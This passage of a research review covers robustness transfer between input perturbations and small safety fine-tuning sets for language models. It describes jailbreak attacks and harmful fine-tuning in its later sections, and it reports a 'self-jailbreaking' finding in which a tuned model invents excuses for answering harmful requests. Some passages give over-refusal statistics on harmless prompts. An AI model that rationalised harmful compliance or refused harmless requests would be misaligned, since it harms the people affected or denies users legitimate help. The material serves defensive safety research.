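A subset chosen to make a model robust to typos can help it with paraphrases only if learning to handle typos also makes it better at handling paraphrases. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of transfer by training on a full dataset with one perturbation and testing with others. Most early results come from image classifiers.

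### Attacks that recolour pixels and attacks that move them

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained a standard image network against five types of attack on 100 classes from ImageNet. Three types limit how much the pixel values can change, but measure the size of the change differently. If an attack changes two colour values by 3 and 4, its L1 size is the sum, 7, its L2 size is the straight-line distance, 5, and its L∞ size is the largest single change, 4. The fourth type limits how much the image's compressed JPEG form can change. The fifth, the elastic attack, moves pixels instead of recolouring them, as if the image were on a stretched rubber sheet.

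One study trained separate networks against each of five attack types at six or seven strengths, then tested every network against all 32 combinations of type and strength. Networks trained against elastic attacks withstood those better than any other type. At high strengths, elastic training raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all four other types, so the transfer to those types was negative.

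Training against L2 attacks carried over better than training against L∞ attacks. It gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against everything else. Geometry may explain part of this. Each image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, and an attack of L∞ size 1 changes each value by at most 1, so its L2 size is at most √150,528, or about 388. A network that withstood every L2 attack of size up to 388 would therefore withstand every L∞ attack of size 1. The reverse does not hold, because an L2 attack of size 388 can change a single value by 200. In the comparison, the L2 limits were 300 times the L∞ limits, fairly close to the ratio of 388.

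Elastic attacks are not bound by the usual L∞ limit of 8. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes the colour values along it by 255, but the picture looks almost the same.

Kang and colleagues warn that testing an attack at only one strength can be misleading. They recommend testing a range of strengths, from one where training against the attack barely affects clean accuracy to one where the attack does serious damage or confuses people. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

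### Random distortions

Elastic distortion transferred much better in Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders's *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020). They trained networks on five image datasets with six corruptions: elastic distortion, occlusion, Gaussian noise, wave distortion, changes in saturation, and blur. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each corruption until it lowered the original network's accuracy by 10 points. Training on elastic distortion, occlusion or waves helped with most unseen corruptions. Training on Gaussian noise helped least, and on one set of animal photographs it made the results worse.

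The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Kang and colleagues trained only on attacked images, using an attack that searched for the most damaging distortion. Gulshad and colleagues used mild random distortions and kept the clean images in training. A mild distortion resembles a small change in viewing angle, so training on such distortions could plausibly help a network recognise objects in general.

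*Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021), a follow-up with six datasets, had better results for Gaussian noise. Robustness to it carried over to other corruptions on three of the six datasets. The paper also includes a test of a CIFAR-10 network trained on four corruptions at once. The table shows accuracy relative to the original network's clean accuracy.

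| Corruption | Seen in training? | Original network | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic distortion | Yes | −10.6 | −3.1 |
| Occlusion | Yes | −10.2 | −0.6 |
| Gaussian noise | Yes | −10.1 | −1.7 |
| Saturation | Yes | −10.4 | −0.2 |
| Waves | No | −10.2 | −5.1 |
| Blur | No | −10.5 | −3.6 |

Training recovered about 9 points on average for the seen corruptions and 6 for the unseen ones, so roughly two-thirds of the gain carried over. Clean accuracy also rose by 1.6 points, which accounts for part of each gain.

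Adversarial training usually failed to carry over to these corruptions. In the 2020 experiments, it lowered accuracy on them, in some cases doubling the original loss. Lower clean accuracy on four of the five datasets probably contributed. The 2021 results were more mixed. Adversarial training helped with every corruption on STL-10, a small set of photographs in ten classes, but did harm on datasets with many similar classes.

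Both papers also report that training on random distortions protects against attacks. In the CIFAR-10 test above, the newly trained network was only 0.25 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. But the attack was weak. It lowered the original network's accuracy by only 10 points, while stronger attacks reduce an unprotected network's accuracy to almost zero. The papers also do not appear to say whether the attacks were recomputed for each new network, and an image altered to fool one network often fails to fool another. These results therefore don't show that random distortions can replace adversarial training.

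### Controlling for clean accuracy

A network that is better in general will usually do better on perturbed images too, which can look like transfer. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, corrected for this in a comparison of 204 ImageNet networks. They fitted a curve β that predicts an ordinary network's accuracy on a changed test set from its clean accuracy, and defined

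effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − β(clean accuracy).

Suppose ordinary networks with 80% clean accuracy typically score 68% on the changed test. A network with the same clean accuracy that scores 71% on the changed test then has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Their main question was whether robustness to artificial edits, such as noise or pixel attacks, carries over to new, unedited photographs. It mostly didn't. Across networks that had special robustness training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, was 0.24. For attacks it was −0.05. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship.)

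A network can also have high effective robustness but poor accuracy. On a test that uses the worst of several nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but were on average 8.5 points less accurate than comparable networks without adversarial training. Robustness did transfer in some cases. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without adversarial training.

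Taori and colleagues then looked for a single edit under which accuracy would predict performance on new photographs. No edit did this consistently, though accuracy under brightness changes or blur was more informative than most. But networks trained on brightness changes or blur did not have substantial effective robustness on new photographs. A developer therefore can't choose a perturbation for the target set just because scores on it correlate with the scores they want to improve.

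### Three explanations

Robustness may carry over when two perturbations require similar changes to the model's parameters, so that training on one helps with the other. The cosine between their target gradients measures how much it helps, as in the three-vector example. Visual resemblance is a poor guide. Elastic and wave distortions look alike, but Gulshad and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, training on elastic distortions lowered accuracy on wave distortions.

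Robustness may also carry over between perturbations with similar frequency content. High-frequency perturbations, such as noise, change sharply from one pixel to the next, while low-frequency ones, such as fog, change slowly across the image. Gulshad and Smeulders cite a 2019 hypothesis by Yin and colleagues that training on Gaussian noise or attacks helps mainly with high-frequency perturbations.

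A network could learn to resist noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, but this would not help it against fog. Suppose four pixels in a row each have a value of 100. Noise might change them to 108, 92, 108 and 92, while fog might change them all to 108. Averaging neighbouring pairs restores 100 in the first case but leaves 108 in the second. Averaging would also lose some fine detail, which might explain why noise training carried over on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, whose classes are easy to tell apart, but not on a set of 200 bird species. However, it did carry over on a set of 196 car models, where details also matter.

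Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because training on blur sometimes lowered accuracy on noise even though both affect fine detail. A network may need to learn different things to handle each, since blur removes real detail and noise adds false detail.

The third explanation is that transfer may fail because the training perturbation is too weak or too strong. Comparing sizes is difficult because pixel differences are a poor measure of how much harm a perturbation does. An attack lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 10 points with an average squared pixel difference of only 0.02, while Gaussian noise needed 12 and waves needed 603 to do the same. Matching perturbations by lost accuracy is more sensible, although the match holds only for the network used to make it.

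These explanations are plausible, but the experiments above do not test them properly. Kang and colleagues, and both papers on random distortions, looked for patterns only after training the networks. A stronger test would first measure how similar two perturbations are, then predict how well robustness would carry over between them, and then check the prediction.

### Code models tuned on perturbed instructions

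In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to instruction tuning. They took about 30,000 programming instructions with solutions and perturbed only the instructions. Character perturbations were typos, swapped letters and changed capitalization. Word perturbations added or substituted synonyms or changed word endings. Sentence perturbations translated the instruction into another language and back, or changed its tense.

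The tuned models had 1 to 7 billion parameters and were tested on 161 short Python problems. The main measure, relative degradation, is the share of its clean score that a model loses when the problem descriptions are perturbed. The table averages results over six models, two of which are the same model at different numerical precisions.

| Tuning data | Clean problems solved | Perturbed problems solved | Relative degradation |
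|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Clean instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Perturbed instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement on perturbed problems came from tuning itself. Perturbing the instructions added only 0.5 points, less than one problem out of 161. It also reduced relative degradation by narrowing the gap between clean and perturbed scores by 1.5 points, but 1.0 of those points came from lower scores on clean problems.

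Tuning on character, word or mixed perturbations significantly reduced relative degradation compared with clean tuning, but tuning on sentence perturbations did not. Most of these tests used the same type of perturbation for tuning and testing, so they provide little evidence about transfer. For one small model, StarCoderBase-1B, Liu and colleagues report how tuning on each type affected robustness to the others.

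| Tuning data for StarCoderBase-1B | Clean test | Character test | Word test | Sentence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Character | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Sentence | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three types | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

Compared with tuning on clean data, tuning on character perturbations raised the score on character-perturbed text by 1.3 points but lowered it by 3.2 points on word-perturbed text and 2.3 on sentence-perturbed text. Tuning on word perturbations lowered the score even on word-perturbed text, by 1.9 points. Relative degradation, the percentage drop from the clean score to the perturbed score, still fell from 13.6% to 3.5% on that test, but only because the clean score dropped even further, by 4.2 points.

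The best evidence of transfer comes from closely related perturbations. On instructions with changed capitals, tuning on clean data scored 14.8%, tuning on typos scored 16.0%, and tuning on swapped letters scored 16.3%, the same as tuning on changed capitals. But when tested on typos and on swapped letters, all three kinds of perturbed tuning scored below clean tuning. One problem is worth 0.6 points, so many of these differences are only two or three problems, and they all come from one weak model.

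Liu and colleagues also varied the share of perturbed instructions from 0% to 100%. They recommend 50% to 70%, which reduced relative degradation by up to 20 points while lowering the clean score by less than 5. Higher shares reduced degradation further but lowered accuracy too much, and the trend was not smooth.

In the last experiment, they held the share at 60% and varied the amount of data. Doubling the data reduced relative degradation by 25% to 35% for four of the six models, and tripling it generally didn't help further. Since the source has only about 30,000 pairs, the larger sets must contain several versions of some pairs. With a quarter or half of the data, clean scores were 15% to 25% lower and relative degradation was 20% to 40% higher.

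### Training on a variety of perturbations

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer more directly, because some perturbations never appear in training. It is a method for training models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The benchmark has 12 perturbations of the text and 16 of the images, including garbled instructions, irrelevant descriptions, noise, blocked views and camera shifts.

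The method trains a model first on perturbed text and then on perturbed images, increasing the severity in steps. It finishes with clean data to restore precision. The table shows the largest gains in how often three models completed simulated tasks.

| Model | Largest gain, seen perturbations | Largest gain, unseen perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 12.60% | 7.77% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.48% | 13.81% |
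| π0 | 16.49% | 5.58% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the largest gain on an unseen perturbation was 95% as large as the largest gain on one seen in training. For π0 it was only 34% as large, so the same training can carry over much better in one model than in another. These figures compare maximums, so the average fraction could be higher or lower. Xie and colleagues describe role spoofing, in which inserted text is made to look as if it came from another speaker, both as held out and as part of training, so it is unclear whether it counts as unseen.

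Variety also helped in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025). They tuned an image network on photographs, half of them overlaid with a faint pattern of triangles. They then tested it on ten easy classes with a denser pattern of hexagons at twice the opacity. The original network scored 26.2%, the tuned one 87.2% and human participants 93.3%.

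Robustness carried over to new shapes and greater opacity, but less well to new colours. A version trained on random shapes in two colour schemes did better on unfamiliar colours, and it beat the other tuned versions by 18% on patterns where every setting was new. This suggests that training data should vary in every property that might change at test time, such as colour and shape. For instruction tuning, adding typos to only one style of question may not be enough.

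### Curation can move robustness from one perturbation to another

Zimmerli and colleagues also compared 36 existing image networks, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their tests, which they call attacks, are corruptions in the sense used here, because the changes to the images were fixed or random and were not chosen to fool a particular network. The success rate is the share of images that a network classified correctly before the change and incorrectly after it.

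Networks with ten times as much training data had a success rate about 3.2 points lower on average. But larger networks are usually trained on larger datasets. In a fit that separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only 0.5 points, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in network size. A network trained on 142 million curated images had the lowest overall rate, 10.3%. Two networks trained on about 155 times as much web data had slightly higher rates.

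Curation had uneven effects. For example, two networks had the same design, but one trained on 2 billion images that passed a quality filter and the other on 2.5 billion images chosen by matching their descriptions to a list of topics. A lower success rate is better.

| Change to the image | Quality filter | Topic matching |
|---|---|---|
| Random hue | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Random brightness | 9.7% | 13.8% |
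| Common corruptions, highest severity | 41.6% | 45.5% |
| Artistic renditions | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Circles, lowest opacity | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| Circles, highest opacity | 87.7% | 77.3% |
| Average over six categories | 24.0% | 24.3% |

The two networks' averages are nearly equal, but the one trained with the quality filter did better on colour changes and much worse on heavy circles. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter removed photographs of partly hidden objects. They did not check the discarded images, and the networks may differ in other details of training, so the cause is uncertain. Still, their suggestion is consistent with the risk, noted for QDIT, that a quality score will exclude rare but useful examples.

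### Which results extend to selected subsets?

Most of the evidence for transfer comes from training without selection. Two experiments changed the amount of data, but both chose the examples at random, so neither shows what a selector would do. Taori and colleagues trained on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet and found that accuracy fell while effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. In the code experiment, smaller sets made relative degradation worse. The two results are hard to compare because the experiments used different measures, and shrinking the code data also removed perturbed examples from training, whereas the ImageNet subsets contained no added perturbations.

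The table lists the main conditions under which robustness has carried over.

| Where robustness carried over | Tested with a selected subset? |
|---|---|
| From L2 attacks to other pixel attacks | No |
| From random elastic distortion, occlusion or waves to most other corruptions | No |
| From one pattern of shapes to other shapes and opacities | No |
| From many text and image perturbations to held-out ones, in robot models | No |
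| From attacks that limit visible change to five unseen attacks | Yes, with a coreset of half the images |
| From broad coverage of concepts to artistic renditions | Yes, with 30% of ImageNet |

The two positive entries in the last column come from image classifiers and are weak evidence that selection itself improved transfer. The coreset experiment had no random subset for comparison, and much of the gain in *Mind the Tail* may come from a better model overall.

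## How few examples are needed to restore or keep a model's safety training?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, even when the new examples look harmless. A developer can counteract this by adding a small set of safety examples or by leaving out the ordinary examples that do the most damage. The two approaches need very different numbers of examples. In one experiment, adding 50 safety examples kept a model's refusals largely intact, whereas researchers have mostly tested filters that keep about 80% of the ordinary data.

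### Training where the refusal signal collapses

A reasoning model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found that many such models show internal signs of refusing a harmful request and then comply anyway. They measured this with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state at one point in the text and estimates the probability of a refusal:

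refusal score = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the internal state, a list of numbers, and the probe learns w and b from examples. The function σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. After training on 256 examples, the probe was right on more than 95% of new examples.

In models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped sharply just before the answer. The selector, Cliff-as-a-judge, subtracts the final score from the plateau score and keeps the training examples with the largest drops. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on one request and from 0.9 to 0.8 on another, the selector prefers the first. The model was heading for a refusal on that request before the score dropped, so a little training might be enough to make it refuse.

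The pool was 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, some stated plainly and some disguised with jailbreak tactics. The table shows results averaged over two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Safety training data | Examples | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro |
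|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.6% | 28.5% | 44.1% |
| Whole pool | 40,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 41.8% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 42.1% |
| Language model as judge | 5,616 | 2.8% | 4.2% | 42.3% |
| Cliff-as-a-judge | 700 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 43.2% |

Training on the 700 examples removed most of the vulnerability and lowered the MMLU-Pro score by less than a point, compared with more than two points for the whole pool. But it was not quite as effective as training on the larger sets. On the 7-billion-parameter model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time after training on the 700 examples and 1.0% after training on the whole pool.

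The comparison shows that a small set can work, but not that the refusal cliff is a good way to choose it. The rules and the judge only accept or reject each example, so their sets include everything they accepted, and 700 of the judge's 5,616 examples might have worked as well. The table also has no random subset of 700. Yin and colleagues did not report over-refusal alongside these results, although a model can lower its attack success rate simply by refusing more requests of every kind.

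### One thousand filtered examples

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) selected examples by the quality of the response instead of by the model's weakness. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer for each, guided by a written policy for one of eight categories, such as self-harm or privacy. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant policy and soundness of reasoning, and only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three.

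To reduce these to 1,000 without losing variety, the selector repeatedly discarded the example with the highest value of

(share of examples from the same source) × (share in the same category).

If an example's source supplies 20% of the remaining data and its category makes up 30%, the value is 0.06. The selector sets the value to zero if either share is below average, which protects examples that come from small sources or belong to rare categories.

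Training on the 1,000 examples cut the average share of unsafe responses from 46% to 6% across five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Scores on five reasoning tests fell by 1.1 points. The next table covers the two smallest Qwen models and includes SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset with 40,000 examples.

| Safety training data | Unsafe responses | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
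| None | 59.4% | 52.3 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 33.4% | 51.0 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 29.1% | 49.9 |
| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 with lower scores | 20.1% | 49.7 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 8.2% | 50.2 |

Using 40 times as much SafeChain data reduced unsafe responses by only 4 points, while choosing examples with higher scores reduced them by 12 without adding any data. The 12-point reduction probably overstates the benefit over random choice, because the comparison set was deliberately weaker. A random sample of 1,000 of the 40,961 examples would have been a better baseline.

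When Wang and colleagues deleted the written reasoning from the examples and kept only the answers, the reasoning models became 18.5 points less safe. Ordinary instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, improved in safety by 14.3 points with the answers alone and by 10.7 with the full examples, so the best small set for one kind of model may not suit another.

Training on STAR-1 also caused over-refusal. Two of the models gave an acceptable answer to only 68.9% of harmless borderline questions, such as how to kill a computer process. Adding 915 harmless variants of the harmful requests, which nearly doubled the size of the training set, raised this to 78.1% but also increased unsafe responses from 6.0% to 9.7%.

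### Fifty examples

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, used far fewer examples. They studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had tuned on 1,000 science and mathematics problems with written reasoning. The original model complied with fewer than 5% of the plain harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark, while the tuned model complied with 80.2%. The tuned model's reasoning often included an excuse for complying, such as that the user might be a security professional.

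They then repeated the tuning, starting from the original model, with 50 randomly chosen STAR-1 examples mixed in. The attack success rate was 4.9%, and scores on science and mathematics tests did not fall. The result was similar for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where the rate was 8.1% instead of 81.7%. Using all of STAR-1 gave 7.8% in the same comparison, so the other 950 examples made almost no difference on plain requests, though jailbreaks still worked considerably more often.

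This experiment shows that 50 examples can preserve a model's refusals, but it did not test whether 50 can restore them. The safety examples were present throughout the tuning, and the starting model already refused nearly everything it should. Repairing a damaged model may take more examples, and the STAR-1 experiments used 1,000 to do so. The 50 were also drawn at random from a strictly filtered set, so 50 random examples from an unfiltered pool might work less well. The evaluation did not cover over-refusal.

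The refusals may also be less secure than the rate suggests. In about 37% of the safe responses, the model's reasoning still contained an argument for complying.

Attack success rates from these studies are hard to compare directly. Yong and Bach counted a response as harmful if it contained even one useful detail, while Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. By that measure, their Llama model trained on STAR-1 gave no unsafe responses to the StrongReject requests.

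### Hard prompts and harmless look-alikes

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, included the random baseline that the other studies lack. They generated 64 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts, and three judge models labeled each response as harmful or not. They defined a prompt's hardness as the share of its responses that at least two judges labeled harmful.

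Gupta and colleagues excluded 2,607 prompts because the model never gave a harmful response to them, so there was nothing to learn, and 5 because it always did, so there was no safe response to copy. For each of the other 2,388, they picked one of the model's own safe responses as the training target. They trained one model on the hardest 1,194 prompts and another on a random 1,194, using the same target for any prompt in both sets.

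They also trained versions with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, which are prompts that use the role play and elaborate framing of a jailbreak but make an innocent request, paired with helpful answers. The table includes a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for which each half had 1,244 prompts.

| Training data | 8B, attack success | 8B, look-alikes refused | 3B, attack success | 3B, look-alikes refused |
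|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Hardest half with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |

Without look-alikes, the choice of prompts hardly mattered. Training on either half nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the models then refused almost anything that resembled a jailbreak. Even on plain harmless prompts, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 4.5% to more than 30%. A small safety set is therefore hard to judge by its attack success rate unless the over-refusal rate is also reported.

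With look-alikes, training on the hardest half instead of the random half lowered attack success by about 3 points but raised refusals of look-alikes by 14 to 19 points. Gupta and colleagues therefore say that selecting for hardness shifts the balance towards safety rather than being a plain improvement.

The results favour hard prompts slightly more than that. On the 8B model, a developer could match the 5.1% attack success of the model trained on the hardest half by sending a random 58% of requests to the model trained on the random half alone, and the rest to the one trained on the random half with look-alikes. This combination would refuse about 58% of look-alikes, while the model trained on the hardest half refuses 49%. On the 3B model, the corresponding figures are 75% and 66%. A different proportion of look-alikes might do better than either, but the experiment tried only one-to-one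 mixing.

The order of the prompts may explain part of the difference, because the hard prompts appeared from hardest to easiest and the random ones in random order. Selection also takes a lot of computation. To find about 1,200 prompts, the developer has to generate 320,000 responses and have three models judge each one.

### Relevant but varied safety examples

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful examples. SafeInstr, an existing defence, mixes in randomly chosen safety examples, usually 2% to 3% of the customer's data. *SPARD* (2026) adds 3%, but uses a determinantal point process to select examples that are relevant and unlike one another.

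In a standard version of this process, the weight given to a pair of examples is

q₁² q₂² (1 − s²),

where q₁ and q₂ are their relevance scores and s is their similarity. Two near-duplicates with relevance 0.9 and similarity 0.95 get a weight of 0.06. If the second example is instead less relevant, at 0.6, but has a similarity of only 0.2 to the first, the weight is 0.28. The process therefore accepts some loss of relevance to avoid repetition, which the scores in LESS do not do.

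On school mathematics and science questions, *SPARD* reports consistently lower attack success rates than SafeInstr under four kinds of harmful fine-tuning, while preserving performance on the customer's task. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from selecting the safety examples, because the method also adds a projection step that constrains the fine-tuning. A fairer baseline would combine random safety examples with the same projection step.

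### Learning which ordinary examples to keep

Instead of adding safety data to the customer's examples, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, use it to decide which of those examples to keep. They give each ordinary example z_j a weight σ_j(ω), determined by adjustable numbers ω, and solve two problems, one inside the other:

choose ω to minimise the average of ℓ(θ*(ω); s_i),

where θ*(ω) minimises the average of σ_j(ω) ℓ(θ; z_j).

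Here ℓ is the loss, θ is the model's parameters and s_i is a safety example. The inner problem is to train the model on the weighted ordinary data, and the outer problem is to find the data weights that give the trained model the lowest loss on the safety data. SEAL is designed to optimize the result of the whole training run, whereas LESS estimates the effect of single training steps.

SEAL trains two copies of the model side by side, because retraining the model after every change to the examples' weights would take far too long. One copy trains on the weighted data and the safety data, and the other on the weighted data alone. If an ordinary example has a higher loss on the first copy than on the second, learning it probably conflicts with staying safe, so SEAL lowers its weight. After training, the developer keeps the examples with the highest weights.

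To save memory, the main experiments used a version that drops the second copy and treats its loss as zero. A hypothetical example shows what this could change.

| Invented example | Loss with safety data | Loss without safety data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Difficult proof | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The full method reduces the weight of the harmful instructions much more than the weight of the proof. The version that needs less compute uses only the first loss, so it treats the two alike and might discard examples that are merely difficult.

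Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, and kept 80%. They measured win rates rather than attack success. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of a model tuned on all the data, so 50% is a tie. On harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 69.3% with SEAL, 56.3% with random selection and 64.5% with SafeInstr. Combining SEAL and SafeInstr gave 77.3%, so removing bad examples and adding safe ones can complement each other. On ordinary instructions, the win rate was 53.9% with SEAL and 50.8% with random selection, so there was no sign of a loss of capability.

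This test favoured the selector, because the budget almost exactly matched the share of ordinary examples in the mixture. The 112,000 "safe" examples also came from the same collection as the 90,000 ordinary ones, so the selector could do well by learning to recognise that collection.

SEAL's advantage over random selection disappeared when less data was kept. On Merlinite-7B, another chat model, keeping 80% of the data improved the safety win rate by 16 to 19 points with SEAL and 5 with random selection. Keeping 20% improved it by about 14 points with SEAL and 15 with random selection. A model trained on a fifth of the data takes fewer training steps, which may be enough to preserve its original safety training. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours to tune the model on all the data.

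When the ordinary data contained no deliberately unsafe examples, SEAL had little to remove. Its win rate on harmful requests was 52.6%, slightly below the 53.5% for random selection.

### Tracing lost safety to training examples

*Follow the Gradient* addresses that harder case, where the data look acceptable and the damage is spread through a very large pool. It reverses the idea behind LESS by removing the training examples whose gradients are most similar to those of a target set of 43,469 unsafe responses.

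The pool was Tulu 3, a public instruction-tuning set with 939,343 examples. The filter calculates gradients for only the last four blocks of layers in a small model (0.6 billion parameters), then compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Processing the whole pool took about an hour on eight H100 processors. The resulting dataset, SafeTulu, leaves out the 20% of examples with the highest scores.

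The table gives attack success rates for GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
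| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu beat random removal on every model, which is good evidence that the gradients identify examples that matter. The judge, a language model that rated each example's safety, was much less effective. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger relative fall, but most models remained easy to attack.

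The safety gain did not come from refusing harmless requests more often. Refusal rates on harmless requests that sound risky were between 3.8 points lower and 1.6 points higher than with training on all the data, which is within the variation between runs. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and programming mostly stayed close to the originals.

For Llama 3.2 1B, attack success fell steadily to 30.3% as the filter removed up to 20% of the data, then returned to 39.0% when it removed 40%. This may be because the filter also discards useful safety examples. At the 20% setting, it had already removed about 40% of the examples that Tulu 3 took from WildJailbreak and a similar safety collection. An example with a harmful request may have a gradient close to the unsafe target even when the response is a refusal. Exempting known safety examples from the filter would test this explanation.

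### Leaving out large gradients

A simpler filter needs no safe or unsafe reference data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that examples with large gradients damage safety training the most, while those with moderate gradients can teach the new task while doing little damage. Examples with very small gradients teach the model almost nothing.

The method first discards examples with extremely low or high loss, which leaves about 68% of the candidates. It then measures the length of each remaining example's gradient and keeps the examples whose lengths are closest to the median. If five examples have gradients of length 1, 3, 4, 5 and 20 and the budget is three, it keeps those with lengths 3, 4 and 5. LESS, which compares only gradient directions, could rank the example with length 20 first.

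On Qwen3-4B, attack success was 2.7% when the filter kept 10% of the candidates, 6.0% when it kept 20%, and 5.5% when it kept 40%. Average performance on the new tasks was 59.3, 58.1 and 57.1 respectively, so keeping less data did not visibly reduce capability. But the comparison has no random subsets of the same sizes, and SEAL's results at 20% suggest that random selection could also preserve safety with so little data. The comparison also omits over-refusal.

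The finding agrees with the multi-stage tuning experiments of Yang, Zeng and Yang, in which a selector that favoured large gradients caused the most forgetting. It is also compatible with choosing the hardest prompts for safety training, because equally large updates can strengthen safety training when the training target is a refusal and overwrite it when the target is a new task.

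## Do small safety training sets hold against unseen jailbreaks?

STAR-1 and Cliff-as-a-judge greatly reduced harmful responses with 1,000 examples or fewer. But attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, so developers also need to know whether a small training set protects against jailbreak types it does not contain.

A model can do well against unseen types of attack and badly against an adaptive attacker, or the reverse. An adaptive attacker observes what the defended model refuses and changes the prompt accordingly. Suppose developers train a model to resist requests disguised as role play. A request disguised as a poem is then an unseen type of attack, even if someone wrote it years earlier for another model. Someone who keeps revising a role-play prompt until this model complies is an adaptive attacker, even though the type of attack is familiar.

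*Rapid Response* (2024) was an early attempt to learn from very few examples of a jailbreak. It assumes that some new attacks will succeed, and that a developer can use a few observed examples to block others. In guard fine-tuning, a language model writes many variations on the observed prompts, and the developer trains a separate filter on them. With this filter, jailbreaks of both observed and unobserved kinds succeeded substantially less often, while refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. Later studies have tried to get the same effect by training the chat model itself.

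### Holding out topics and attack styles

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) held some topics and attack styles out of training. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests and disguised them using 20 attack styles, which gave 61,830 prompts including the originals. They trained on six groups of topics, such as cybercrime and self-harm, and 11 attack styles, such as putting the request in the past tense. They tested on three other groups of topics (weapons and drugs, non-violent crime, and health) and the other nine styles.

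The researchers trained four models with direct preference optimisation, which uses two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Each model trained only on prompts that had made it give an unsafe answer. That answer served as the worse one, and another model supplied the better one.

Attack success rates on the held-out prompts fell by 10 to 30 points. For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, while Qwen-2.5-7B improved steadily as the data grew. Model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, which is nine times as large.

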